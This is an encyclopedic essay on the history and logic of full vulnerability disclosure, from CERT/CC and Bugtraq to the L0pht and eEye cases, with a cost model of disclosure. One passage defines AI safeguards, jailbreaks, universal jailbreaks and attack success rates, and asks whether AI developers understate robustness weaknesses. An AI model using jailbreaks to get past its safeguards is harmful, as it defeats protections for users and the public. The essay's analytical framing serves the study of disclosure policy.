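# Full disclosure in software security, and whether secrecy also shields AI developers' robustness claims

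## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways of disclosing them

In computer security, full disclosure is the practice of publishing the details of a software flaw as early as possible, whether or not the software's maker has repaired it. It became a movement in the 1990s, when security researchers began posting their findings to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that software companies ignored or denied flaws that outsiders could not see, and that publicizing the flaws, often with working attack code, got them repaired. Their opponents, many of them at the software companies, replied that the same posts armed criminals. Developers of AI models now publish figures on how well their products resist attempts at misuse, which raises a similar question about whether a company has reason to understate weaknesses that outsiders cannot see.

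### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In November 2017, a person at a Mac running macOS High Sierra, then Apple's newest operating system, could log in as "root", the account with full control of the machine, by leaving the password empty, though it sometimes took a few tries. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-026* (2017), from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, gives the dates. On 13 November, a user of Apple's developer forum mentioned the trick as a tip for people who had trouble logging in, and apparently nobody raised an alarm. On 28 November, the software developer Lemi Orhan Ergin told Apple about it in a public Twitter post. Apple released a fix on 29 November.

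A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets someone do what its security is meant to prevent. Apple (2017) traced the Mac vulnerability to a logic error in the code that checks credentials. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988, counts bad configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as sources of vulnerabilities, as well as programming errors.

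An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC uses the word only for software, but the wider sense is more useful here because the Mac exploit consisted of a few keystrokes. Malicious code already on a Mac could also use the same flaw to take full control. A proof of concept is an exploit meant to show that a vulnerability is real. Ergin's post worked as one, since any reader with an affected Mac could repeat what it described.

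The vendor is the company that makes and sells the software, here Apple, and a patch is the vendor's update that replaces the faulty code. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances. Apple repaired the product on 29 November, but each Mac remained vulnerable until the update reached it.

### Whom to tell, and when

Private reporting means telling only the vendor or a trusted intermediary, with no fixed date for publication. The vendor decides when to repair the flaw and when to tell the public. One reason to report privately is that criminals are less likely to use a flaw few people have heard of. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* adds some self-interested reasons on the vendors' side, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press. CERT/CC also points out that data on what happens to undisclosed flaws are hard to get because the flaws are hidden. A vendor that secretly repaired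 a flaw in a week and one that left it unrepaired for years both leave little trace, so most claims about how vendors behave under secrecy rest on cases that later became public.

Full disclosure means making the details of a vulnerability public, typically with a proof of concept. Some practitioners never contact the vendor, and others do so at the time of publication or shortly before. They argue that full disclosure lets customers defend themselves, press the vendor for a fix and make better-informed purchases. They also argue that it lets other researchers confirm the finding, which a vaguer report may not allow.

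Ergin's post comes close to this, since he told Apple and the public in the same message. According to eWeek's *Root Password Flaw Reported in Apple macOS High Sierra*, he said that he wanted only to draw attention to a problem that had already appeared on Apple's forum without getting a response. Silicon UK's *Apple Fixes Serious MacOS Password Bug* (2017) reported criticism of him for going public. The forum post had gone unanswered for fifteen days, and Apple fixed the flaw one day after the tweet. But the post was a tip in a help thread, not a report to a security team, so the delay is weak evidence of how Apple would have handled a proper private report.

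Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing later, after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the ideal course:

1. The finder reports the flaw, and the vendor verifies the report and acknowledges it quickly.
2. The vendor tells the finder how long a patch will take, and both agree to publish on the same day.
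3. The finder may test the patch before its release, and the two sides exchange drafts of their announcements.
4. On the agreed date the vendor releases the patch, and both publish.

The announcement usually leaves out the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an attack from it.

People used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC and many others dropped the name because vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing before a patch existed, and finders called vendors irresponsible for taking so long to patch. CERT/CC has not always distinguished the two terms. In one version of its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, "responsible" disclosure means that the finder imposes a timetable, while "coordinated" disclosure means that the finder and vendor negotiate one. Another version treats the terms as old and new names for the same practice.

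An important question is who controls the publication date. A disclosure deadline is a date, fixed in advance, on which the finder publishes even if no fix exists. Without one, a patient finder can end up waiting indefinitely for a slow vendor, which is private reporting in effect. Official advice now leans against long delays. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies warn that a long embargo (an agreed period of silence) does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw too.

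### Four propositions in one argument

Advocates of full disclosure tend to argue that vulnerability details should be published because secrecy shields vendors. This argument contains at least four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. Bruce Schneier (2001) defended all four together in his monthly security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*.

1. Vendors who can keep a flaw secret delay repairing it, or deny that it exists.
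2. Publication makes the repair come sooner.
3. A description of the flaw is not enough to move the vendor; it takes working code.
4. What the public gains from publication outweighs the help it gives to attackers.

The claim about delay and denial concerns vendors' incentives and does not assume that vendors are malicious. To repair a flaw, a vendor has to spend staff time and make an awkward announcement. If the flaw stays secret, the harm falls mostly on customers, who cannot complain about something they have never heard of. Evidence that vendors repair privately reported flaws about as fast as published ones would count heavily against the claim.

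Even if vendors delay repairs while a flaw is secret, publishing it might not speed them up. A vendor could answer the bad publicity with a press release, rush out a patch that doesn't work, or already be working as fast as its engineers can. Comparing similar secret and published flaws would help test this, but researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Some may publish because the vendor has already stalled for months, which would make published flaws look slower to repair than they otherwise would.

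One argument for publishing working exploit code is that vendors can dismiss anything less. Schneier argued that a vendor can deny a flaw is real if the researcher gives only a vague warning, and can call it theoretical if the researcher gives technical details without code. Code also lets outsiders check that the patch closes the hole. The Mac flaw can't test these arguments, because its description was itself the exploit. For most flaws, getting from knowing about a weakness to having a working exploit takes skill and time.

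Exploit code that leaves a vendor no room to deny a flaw also saves unskilled attackers from having to write it themselves. The more detail a vendor needs before it will act, the more publication helps attackers. Whether the public still benefits overall depends heavily on whether attackers already knew about the flaw, which outsiders rarely know at the time. If they did, keeping it secret protects little besides the vendor's reputation.

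### The window of exposure

Weighing these effects requires a common measure, and Schneier (2000) had proposed one a year earlier in *Crypto-Gram*, which he called the window of exposure. It is the area under a curve that plots the danger from one vulnerability over time, from the day the product ships to the day the last copy is safe. He divides the curve into five phases. At first nobody knows of the flaw, so there is no danger. Then someone discovers it, and the danger depends entirely on who that is. An announcement tells more people about it. An automatic attack tool then raises the danger steeply, because people who could not have written the tool can run it. Finally the vendor issues a patch, and the danger shrinks as customers install it, though some never do.

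Everyone in the dispute wants to minimize the total risk from a vulnerability over time. Advocates of secrecy try to limit how many people can attack, while advocates of publication accept a higher risk in the meantime to try to get the vendor to fix the flaw sooner.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a few criminals know of a secret flaw and use it for 10 break-ins a day until the vendor repairs it. Publishing the flaw would raise this to 400 a day, but would pressure the vendor into producing a patch in 10 days. Assume for simplicity that the patch ends the danger at once. Publication then leads to 400 × 10 = 4,000 break-ins. Secrecy leads to the same number after 400 days, so publication results in fewer break-ins only if the vendor would otherwise have taken longer than that to produce a patch.

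In general, let *s* be the daily break-ins under secrecy and *p* the daily break-ins after publication, and let *S* and *P* be the days that the vendor needs in each case. Publication wins when *p* × *P* is less than *s* × *S*, which is the same as saying

*S* / *P* > *p* / *s*.

The vendor's slowness under secrecy, as a multiple of its speed under publicity, has to exceed the factor by which publication multiplies attacks. In the example publication multiplies attacks by 40, so the vendor has to be more than 40 times as slow in secret. The dispute therefore turns on how slow vendors are under secrecy and how much publication multiplies attacks, and modest changes to either can flip the answer:

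| Break-ins a day, secret | Break-ins a day, published | Days to patch after publication | Cost of publication | Publication wins if the secret repair takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 400 days |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 40 days |
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 40 days |
| 10 | 400 | 30 | 12,000 | 1,200 days |
| 0 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | never, unless attackers find the flaw later |

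The last row, where only an honest researcher has found the flaw, is the best case for opponents of full disclosure. The third row, where criminals are already exploiting the flaw, is closer to what advocates have in mind.

The same invented numbers show why a deadline appeals as a compromise. Suppose the finder tells the vendor privately and sets a 90-day deadline. If the vendor delivers a patch on day 60, there are 600 break-ins, compared with 4,000 from immediate publication. If the vendor misses the deadline and needs 10 more days after the flaw becomes public, there are 900 + 4,000 = 4,900, which is worse than immediate publication. On these figures, the deadline leads to fewer break-ins on average than immediate publication as long as more than about one vendor in five meets it.

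The model leaves things out, and they don't all favour the same side. A patch does not end the danger at once. Schneier mentioned credit card thefts in early 2000 that exploited a hole in Microsoft's web server software, for which a patch had existed for a year and a half. Part of the area under the curve is therefore beyond the vendor's control, however the finder disclosed the flaw. Windows of exposure also overlap, since a large product has many open flaws at any one time. And the model covers a single flaw, whereas a good part of the case for publication concerns future flaws, because a vendor that expects public embarrassment may take more care before it ships.

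AI developers are vendors too, though the fit is imperfect. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model in small steps, can be tricked into wrong answers, and then had trouble working out whom to coordinate with. For a single company's model, the vendor is clear and mostly just the vocabulary is new. A safeguard is training, filters or monitoring that an AI developer adds to stop harmful use of a model. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model past its safeguards, so it is the equivalent of an exploit. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works across most or all of the requests a safeguard should block, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one each time. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests attempted, that get past a defence, and the choice of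 denominator can matter a great deal. In an invented example, if testers try each of 100 harmful requests 10 times and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 requests, the rate is 2% by attempts and 15% by requests. A robustness claim is a developer's or researcher's published statement of how well a model or defence resists attack, often given as an attack success rate.

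## Private reporting and the founding of Bugtraq, 1988 to 1995

People argued about publishing security flaws long before software existed. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition, picked two famous British locks, one by Chubb and one by Bramah. Bramah's firm had for decades offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open its lock, which took Hobbs 51 hours over 16 days. Some people complained that discussing the weaknesses of locks openly would teach burglars how to exploit them. Hobbs's side replied that burglars already knew about the weaknesses and customers didn't. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist working in France, argued that an army should expect the enemy to get hold of its cipher system, so only the key should have to stay secret. His principle was advice for designers, and it doesn't settle what to do about a flawed product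 that thousands of people already depend on, which was the problem facing administrators of Unix machines in the late 1980s.

### How a report travelled through CERT/CC

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, knocked out a sizeable part of the Internet. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up CERT/CC the same month. Much of the evidence about how the centre handled flaws comes from arguments on Bugtraq in 1994. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who took part in them, knew CERT/CC well but did not work there. Spafford (1994) explained in *FIRST and CERT* that the centre took reports of flaws, contacted the vendors and then tried, "sometimes with great pain", to get fixes from them. Some vendors cooperated and some never responded.

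CERT/CC could check very little itself. Spafford wrote a few days later that response teams outside the vendors usually had no source code and often lacked the systems to test a flaw or a fix. They could also be sued over bad advice. So the centre depended on the vendor, which had the most to lose from the answer, to say whether a flaw was present in a given version.

CERT/CC told Congress in 1996 that, unless there was a major threat, it published nothing about a vulnerability until a repair or workaround existed, along with instructions for installing it. It then sent an advisory to the whole Internet. Paul Vixie (1994), a developer whose own software had been the subject of a recent advisory, wrote that attackers usually found a hole and used it widely before some honest administrator noticed and told CERT/CC. The centre told the vendors, and some of them produced a patch while others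 ignored the report. CERT/CC then announced that the hole existed, without details. The remaining attackers worked out the details first, and the defenders did so later. Vixie still thought this was about the least bad option, because nobody had a way to inform only the honest people.

The rule set no deadline. A flaw normally became public when the vendor released a patch, so a vendor that did nothing also avoided the announcement. However, CERT/CC could publish a workaround, if it had one, without the vendor's patch, and when several vendors shared a flaw, one vendor's fix could lead to an advisory that exposed the others. A company whose product alone had the flaw faced no such pressure. CERT/CC could do little if a vendor did not act on a report, as Spafford was still telling Bugtraq's readers in December 1996. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit only later.

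The rule affected administrators most when attackers were already at work. Perry Metzger (1994) was responsible for security at a large brokerage and trading operation during an outbreak of problems with Sendmail, the program that carried much of the Internet's email. He had to decide whether to disconnect the firm's business from the network, so he phoned CERT/CC and asked whether an attacker needed a direct connection to the machine and whether removing one component would close the hole. Each time, he said, the answer was "We can't tell you." He eventually got the information he needed from friends and from contacts at Sun, which made his Unix machines.

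Spafford said he had complained about the same incident himself, and that CERT/CC had largely become an organisation that helped clean up after break-ins "because of their disclosure policy". He also suggested that "can't tell you" sometimes meant the staff had no idea. Some users had stopped cooperating by then. Bennett Todd (1994) wrote that his site no longer reported flaws to CERT/CC, and that the centre could learn about them from public forums like everybody else.

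### Closed lists

Some administrators tried sharing details of security flaws only among themselves. The best-known attempt was the Security-Digest list, usually called Zardoz, which Neil Gorsuch ran from 1989 to 1991. Its members, mostly Unix administrators and programmers, discussed weaknesses in their systems. Gorsuch approved each member individually, mainly by checking the account that sent the request. For instance, he accepted people who wrote from a root account or were listed as administrators in the Internet's registry.

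This was a weak test of honesty, since an intruder who has taken over a machine controls its root account. Intruders could also get the postings without joining. Hackers hunted for copies of the list's archive, and one badly protected copy was enough to expose all of it. Members regularly worried about leaks, and hackers were in fact passing the postings around. *Phrack*, a magazine for hackers, even ran a parody of the security experts' secret conversations. So an honest administrator who wasn't on Zardoz could be less informed than a well-connected intruder.

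By then, others were arguing for openness. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a practitioner's later recollection, describes disclosure in 1992 as very controversial and mostly kept quiet. It treats Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema's 1993 paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, as the turning point. Farmer knew the closed system from inside. He told the magazine *;login:* in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that he had been about the sixth or seventh person CERT/CC hired. He and Venema encouraged administrators to test their own machines as an intruder would. They also announced SATAN, a free scanner that would automate much of this testing. According to flyingpenguin, Hewlett-Packard warned its customers before SATAN came out, and the tool affected vendors more than any single published flaw because every customer could now produce a report.

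### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 because he was dissatisfied with the existing arrangements, particularly CERT/CC. Bugtraq's charter, which Chasin repeated in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994), set the list aside for "*detailed* discussion of UNIX security holes", including how to exploit and fix them. The list was not for breaking into systems. Members could post without a vendor's permission or a patch, so unlike at CERT/CC, whoever found a flaw chose when to disclose it.

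The earliest surviving thread in Bugtraq's archive, from November 1993, is about a CERT/CC advisory. Other threads from that month discuss a security hole in xterm, a program for typing commands in a window. One person who wrote about xterm that month worked at Sun, so vendors' staff were reading the list almost from the start. The archive has 189 messages from May 1994. Chasin counted about 2,000 members in October 1994, and there were 2,500 by May 1995.

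List members disagreed about how and when to disclose flaws. Pete Hartman polled readers in December 1994 and got only 25 usable replies, which he reported in *disclosure list announcement* (1994). Two opposed full disclosure, seven wanted it in timed stages, and three wanted all the details published but no easy exploits. John DiMarco, whom Doug Siebert (1994) quoted, had proposed a staged approach he called "time-lapsed full disclosure". The finder would wait for a patch, announce the flaw and the patch together, and publish the details some weeks later, without scripts. Even Spafford, whom list members tended to treat as the enemy of disclosure, favoured publishing details after a fix or after a long enough time, but he opposed publishing exploits immediately.

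Bugtraq had its own problem with noise. For most of its first two years, Chasin let nearly everything through, once including what looked like credit card data. In February 1995 he threatened to remove offenders and ban everyone else at their domains. On 5 June he moved the list to a server at Brown University and began approving messages before they went out, citing the "ridiculous amount of noise". He did not mention vendors or dangerous exploits as reasons. Bugtraq remained the main place to publish new flaws for years, fell silent in 2021 and reopened in August 2026.

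### The SCO patches of November 1994

The best test of Bugtraq's argument for full disclosure involved the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), which sold a version of Unix for personal computers. Neil Woods and Karl Strickland, who published security advisories from Britain under the name 8lgm, had found several ways for an ordinary user of an SCO machine to become root. They reported these to SCO and later told the company they were going to publish them.

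In a Bugtraq post of 4 December 1994, Strickland wrote that an SCO engineer, Bela Lubkin, had initially said the company would fix the problems only in its next release. On 25 November Lubkin wrote that getting a proper fix out within six weeks "would be a heroic act". 8lgm published its advisories a few days later. SCO released patches for five programs on 30 November, which Strickland reckoned was about two days after the advisories.

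The same day, Lubkin (1994) wrote on Bugtraq that SCO had known about the flaws for quite a while and had had more than enough time to fix them. "We were slacking", he wrote, and work in earnest began only when 8lgm said it would publish. The programmers had already put fixes into the code for future products but had not built versions for the machines that customers owned. He added that 8lgm's tactics made it "impossible for management to ignore the problem". His account is unusually good evidence because it comes from the vendor's side and he was angry with 8lgm when he wrote it, though he said he was not speaking for SCO. Lubkin complained that 8lgm had refused to wait a little longer, but Strickland replied that it had offered another week if SCO gave a reason, and had received no answer.

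Christopher Klaus (1994), who ran a security company, posted SCO's announcement under the heading *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*. Another member, Casper Dik, asked him where the full disclosure was. It was a fair question, because the 8lgm advisories had named the vulnerable programs but left out how to exploit them. Klaus answered that he meant telling the world instead of a few organisations. In the case he cited, SCO acted without a published exploit, which counts against the idea that vendors respond only to working code. But 8lgm had published exploit scripts before, and SCO could reasonably expect more. Later in the decade, people used exploits much more deliberately to put pressure on vendors.

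8lgm had held back the details because readers had criticised its earlier, more explicit advisories. Woods wrote in *In reply to comments about new policy* (1994) that the softer policy had made the work harder, since certain vendors now felt "under no pressure to provide fixes at all". A regular poster who called himself der Mouse (1994) and ran NetBSD, a free version of Unix, also complained that he couldn't tell from the new advisories whether his system was vulnerable.

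SCO rushed out its patches. Its announcement called them preliminary and said that the company had not fully tested them and could not officially support them. Two days before, Spafford had written that, from what people at various computer companies told him, full disclosure only sometimes made them release fixes with less testing. Klaus had also asked around and heard that vendors gave public flaws a higher priority. Lubkin's post supports much of both accounts. Richard Huddleston (1994) offered the post to Spafford as the evidence he had been asking for, but conceded that the threat had rushed bad patches out.

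Spafford wanted better evidence than anecdotes, including his own, so he sketched an experiment. Without telling vendors about the test, researchers would select flaws of similar severity, publish a randomly chosen half, report the others privately, and compare the vendors' responses. This would have directly tested whether publication changed how vendors responded. A fairly serious objection is that it would also have meant publishing flaws at random in systems that people relied on.

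The patches also showed that a vendor gained little time by fixing a flaw and withholding the details. 8lgm had not reported one of the five flaws, in a program called pt_chmod, but by 3 December it had worked out the flaw by taking SCO's patch apart. Strickland argued that hackers had the time and skill to take patches apart and most administrators didn't, so withholding details after a patch mainly disadvantaged the administrators.

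### How strong the evidence of neglect is

Lubkin's admission is the clearest contemporary record of a vendor delaying action on reported flaws, but it doesn't establish how long SCO waited. 8lgm put dates in the names of its advisories, and the one for the sadc program has the date 7 January 1992. If that is when the group found the flaw, it stayed open for almost three years, though SCO may have learned of it much later. The advisory for another of the programs, prwarn, has the date 12 November 1994, which would leave SCO just 18 days.

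The evidence about other vendors comes mostly from the people who reported the flaws. Woods said that 8lgm gave CERT/CC a script for a flaw in a mail program in May 1994, then gave it to several people at Sun that autumn, and still saw no fix by December. Earlier, after 8lgm published an exploit for Sun's mail software, Sun released a patch that stopped the script but, according to Woods, made a related attack easier. Alan Cox (1997), a Linux developer, later complained that CERT/CC had known about a flaw in Sun's Solaris system for over a year without warning users. Strickland claimed, without saying how he knew, that a flaw in lpd, the Unix printing service, had been known since about 1986 and that CERT/CC considered it too hot to handle.

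All of these complaints come from people who had some reason to be annoyed. Since prompt private fixes left little trace, we can't tell from the archive what share of reports vendors neglected. Spafford, who had no quarrel with the vendors, agreed that some were slow, but he said in May 1994 that few would respond faster to wide disclosure. The SCO episode, six months later, is at least one case against that claim.

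Later accounts from within the movement simplify or soften this history. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq from 1996 to 2001, recalled that in its early days "vendors weren't making any patches". That can't be literally right, since Vixie, writing at the time, described some vendors producing patches and others ignoring the reports. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that took over Bugtraq that year, wrote that full disclosure was never about embarrassing vendors and existed only to give people the knowledge to protect themselves. Metzger would probably have accepted that description in 1994, since he had only wanted his questions answered. But Woods and Klaus were also trying to make vendors act, and they said so.

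## Exploit code as pressure on vendors, 1996 to 2000

SCO's engineers hurried in 1994 because 8lgm was about to publish, and the advisories that followed contained no exploits. Over the next few years, many researchers came to think that vendors could too easily dismiss a description of a flaw. In the sequence they had in mind, a vendor ignores a private report, the researcher publishes a description, and a spokesman calls the problem theoretical. The researcher then publishes a program that breaks in, journalists write about it, customers complain, and the vendor releases a patch.

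Schneier argued that working code makes it hard for vendors to dismiss a flaw as "theoretical". Until someone publishes it, customers have the researcher's word against the vendor's, and few of them can judge who is right. Vendors made their money from new features. In The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015), the Rice University computer scientist Dan Wallach said that people only spend money on "real problems, as opposed to hypothetical ones".

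Publishing exploit code proves that a flaw is real and puts customers in danger until the vendor acts, two effects that advocates of publication often did not distinguish. A researcher could prove the flaw without endangering customers by showing the code only to the vendor and a few independent experts. So when a vendor acted after an exploit came out, it matters whether the vendor had doubted the flaw was real or had been in no hurry to fix it.

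Exploit code also lets outsiders test a patch by installing it and running the exploit again. In PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, Marc Maiffret of the security firm eEye gave this as a reason for publishing details, and added that organisations needed them to update their intrusion detection systems. The test can show that a patch has failed but not that it has closed the hole, because the vendor may have blocked only that one program, as Woods said Sun did with 8lgm's mail script.

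### The L0pht and Windows passwords

The L0pht (pronounced "loft") was a group of hackers who shared a workspace in Boston and went by handles such as Mudge and Weld Pond. On their website, they quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" and put their slogan below it, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

It is unclear which vulnerability Microsoft meant, and former members of the group gave Jericho (2017) different answers for *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*. One thought it was the way Windows handled passwords, and Weld Pond suggested a flaw in remote access. Mudge remembered a magazine article in which Microsoft called the group's password cracker a theoretical risk. Weld Pond dated the slogan to about 1995, but Mudge placed it soon after the cracker, which came out in 1997. Mudge also said that Eric Allman, who wrote Sendmail, had told him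 much the same thing in person well before Microsoft did.

Microsoft's reply to Schneier in June 1998 is better documented. Schneier had announced that Microsoft's software for private connections across the Internet was too weak to use. According to *Windows NT Security Under Fire* (Oakes, 1998), Microsoft countered that updates had fixed most of the problems and that others were too theoretical to be a major concern. According to *Firm Finds Big Security Holes in Windows NT* (Lemos, 1998), Microsoft confirmed the problems on the day of the announcement. Microsoft disputed how serious the flaws were but did not deny that they existed.

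The L0pht's work on passwords best shows how such a dispute develops, because each step has a date. By the end of March 1997, the programmer Jeremy Allison and the consultant Yobie Benjamin had released a tool that extracted password hashes from Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business networks. Hashes are scrambled versions of passwords that are meant to be impractical to reverse. In *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords* (Lange, 1997), Mike Nash, who directed marketing for NT Server, acknowledged the flaw but stressed that an attacker needed administrator privileges.

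On 11 April, Mudge and Weld (1997) posted *release of L0phtCrack for NT* to Bugtraq, announcing a program that recovered the passwords from those hashes. The post mentions no earlier report to Microsoft. The weakness came from LAN Manager, an older Microsoft system that NT still supported. LAN Manager converted each password to capital letters, padded or cut it to 14 characters, and hashed each half of seven characters separately, so an attacker could guess each half on its own.

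LAN Manager scrambled each seven-character half of a password separately, so Mudge and Weld needed only 39⁷, or about 137 billion, guesses to try every combination of 39 characters (the letters, the digits and three others). The search took an ordinary PC a little over three days. If LAN Manager had scrambled all 14 characters together, the same search would have needed 39¹⁴ guesses and taken that PC about a billion years.

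Nash advised using strong passwords. In Lange (1997), *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, he said this made such attacks "very, very easy to avoid". Mudge replied that L0phtCrack would also find passwords made of a random mixture of letters, digits and symbols. Administrators could test both claims by running L0phtCrack on their own networks.

The L0pht also said its next version would extract passwords from a remote machine without administrator privileges. Nash called this claim "unsubstantiated". Mudge hoped to give Microsoft at least a week to prepare a fix.

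The next version, released in July, worked without administrator's privileges, though not quite as promised. It attacked the data that computers exchange when a user logs in over the network, so an intruder had to be able to listen to that traffic. In a Bugtraq post of 15 July, *L0phtcrack 1.5* (1997), the group said that Microsoft now had a "fix" based on the L0pht's information, but that the group knew of no site able to deploy it widely. Microsoft dismissed a claim in April, the L0pht then demonstrated most of it, and Microsoft had a fix by mid-July. This is close to the sequence that advocates described, except that it did not begin with a private report.

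The fix was less impressive. Swoyer (1997), in *Backward Compatibility Keeps NT 5.0 Vulnerable*, explained that it added a setting that let administrators turn off the old LAN Manager logins. They had to change the setting by hand, and many didn't know to do so. Sites that still ran LAN Manager servers couldn't use the fix because it would have locked those servers out. Some older Windows and MS-DOS clients could also lose their connections.

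Mudge also used L0phtCrack to check Microsoft's recent update to NT, which encrypted the stored hashes and added signatures to network messages. He said that the encryption did nothing for passwords crossing the network, and that trivial changes to L0phtCrack would defeat the signatures. In February 1998, *L0phtCrack 2.0 Released* (Mudge and Weld, 1998) announced a much more polished product that included the network attack. L0phtCrack was still breaking Windows passwords in 2000. The code had forced Microsoft to respond, but Microsoft kept the underlying design because its customers' older machines depended on it.

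The L0pht had reasons to publish besides pressing Microsoft. Mudge told Fisher (2018), in *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out‘*, that he first wrote the program at work because he needed to test Windows passwords. The Windows version cost about twenty dollars and became a popular way to demonstrate password cracking, partly because it looked good on screen. The trade press also gained from the story. CMP Media, which owned the paper that interviewed Mudge, quoted his promise to "blow Microsoft out of the water" in a press release, *Boston Hackers Post on Web Site Easy-to-Use Program* (1997).

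### Back Orifice

Another hacker group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice in August 1998, its name a play on Microsoft's BackOffice server software. Once installed on a Windows 95 or 98 machine, the program let an outsider control it over the Internet, often without the owner noticing. Christien Rioux, a L0pht member known as Dildog, wrote its successor, Back Orifice 2000, which also ran on Windows NT.

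Back Orifice is a weak example of exploit code forcing a repair because it did not depend on a particular vulnerability. An attacker had to trick the owner into running it, and it then did what Windows allowed any program to do. Its developers could fairly say that Windows 95 and 98 gave every program too much power, but Microsoft had no faulty code to patch. Antivirus companies could update their products to detect Back Orifice, which protected customers from that program but left the design of Windows unchanged. The release drew a lot of publicity and gave unskilled attackers a convenient tool.

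### Levy and the supply of exploits

Many of the exploits that forced repairs used buffer overflows. A program that copies outside data into a fixed space in memory should first check that the data will fit. Without that check, any excess overwrites whatever lies next to that space, which can include the record of which instruction to run next. An attacker who controls the excess can then make the computer run code they choose.

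Levy, who took over Bugtraq in May 1996, published an article in the hackers' magazine *Phrack* later that year, under his handle, Aleph One, explaining how to exploit stack buffer overflows. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" was the first good public tutorial on the subject. The Morris worm had used an overflow in 1988, and Mudge had written about the technique in 1995, but Levy took readers through it one step at a time. Those who followed him could work out whether a crash they had found would let an attacker in. Some of them used the tutorial to write exploits, but it could also teach programmers what to avoid.

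As moderator, Levy allowed posts that contained or linked to working code, including the L0pht's announcements of L0phtCrack. He also circulated vendors' fixes. In June 1999 he forwarded a Microsoft bulletin about a web server flaw a few hours after its release, on the same day that eEye's advisory about the flaw appeared on the list. Bugtraq readers, including attackers, could therefore learn of both the attack and the defence in the same place.

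It is hard to say how much Levy added to the supply of exploits, because Internet use was growing fast and businesses were moving to Windows NT, which gave researchers a large new target. Dildog told Fisher that he had written the first buffer overflow exploit for Windows. He published an advisory on an overflow in Internet Explorer 4, Microsoft's web browser, and included the exploit. The L0pht also posted a harmless demonstration link that locked up the visitor's processor. Weld Pond recalled that Microsoft then e-mailed to ask for such reports before publication and promised to fix the flaws. He called this the first coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC had worked roughly that way since 1988, but the arrangement may well have been new for Microsoft and the L0pht.

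### eEye and Microsoft's web server, June 1999

eEye, a small firm in southern California, found its best-known overflow while testing a vulnerability scanner called Retina. The flaw was in Internet Information Server 4.0, the program with which Microsoft's customers ran their websites, and eEye estimated that it affected about 90% of the web servers running on Windows NT. An intruder could take over the whole machine. CERT/CC rated the flaw more serious than 95% of those people reported to it.

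According to eEye's *Retina vs. IIS4, Round 2, KO* (1999), the firm reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 June with everything needed to reproduce the attack, and Microsoft confirmed it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Pushes Microsoft to Fix Program Security Flaw* (1999), eEye's chief executive, Firas Bushnaq, said that on 10 June Microsoft claimed to have written a patch but wanted to wait before posting it. He said eEye asked for news on Sunday and Monday and heard nothing on Monday. On Tuesday, 15 June, eEye published the flaw and a program that exploited it.

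That evening Microsoft (1999) sent its customers a bulletin with a workaround, which was to switch off the feature that contained the flaw. Microsoft released the patch on 17 June, according to the bulletin's revision history, though a press report put the release on the morning of the 18th.

Scott Culp, a Microsoft security manager, called Bushnaq "irresponsible" and said the company had wanted to test its patch properly. The testing had some value, because after 15 June Microsoft found similar flaws in the handling of two other file types, and the patch it released repaired all three. A patch issued on 10 June would probably have missed two of them. But the workaround took only a few clicks and needed little testing, and customers could have had it a week earlier. Microsoft's policy was to say nothing until it had a patch, so customers learned of the workaround on the day eEye published.

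Microsoft had already confirmed the flaw, so its engineers didn't need the exploit to be convinced, but it did affect the public argument over how bad the flaw was. Microsoft's bulletin said that attackers could crash the server and could run their own code "under certain conditions". Bushnaq complained in InternetNews' *Microsoft Confirms IIS Server Security Hole* (1999) that this hid the real danger, and said that other organisations, including big security companies, had reproduced the attack and gained full control. Marc Maiffret (1999), in *Update to IIS hole*, wrote that eEye's program was only crashing the server for some of those who had tried it. The exploit at least gave customers something to test, which two competing press statements would not have done.

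eEye also published a small filter that blocked the attack without switching off the feature, according to ESJ's *Exploit Calls into Question IIS Security* (1999). An analyst told ESJ that the timing was bad for Microsoft, which was about to sell Windows 2000 as its highest-quality product ever. This was the sort of commercial embarrassment that advocates of disclosure counted on. eEye had its own product to sell, of course, and it had put the name of its scanner in the title of the advisory.

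It is hard to tell whether publishing the exploit sped up the patch, which came two days later. In Moore (1999), *Microsoft flaw debated*, a Microsoft spokesman said that customers would rather wait "a couple of extra days" for a patch than have the public know about the flaw. If Microsoft was really that close to releasing the patch, eEye's publication did almost nothing for Microsoft's customers and gave attackers the exploit two days before the fix. If Microsoft would otherwise have waited for weeks, publication is easier to justify. Microsoft had heard of no break-ins by 18 June, but it later added to its bulletin that it had received reports of attacks on customers.

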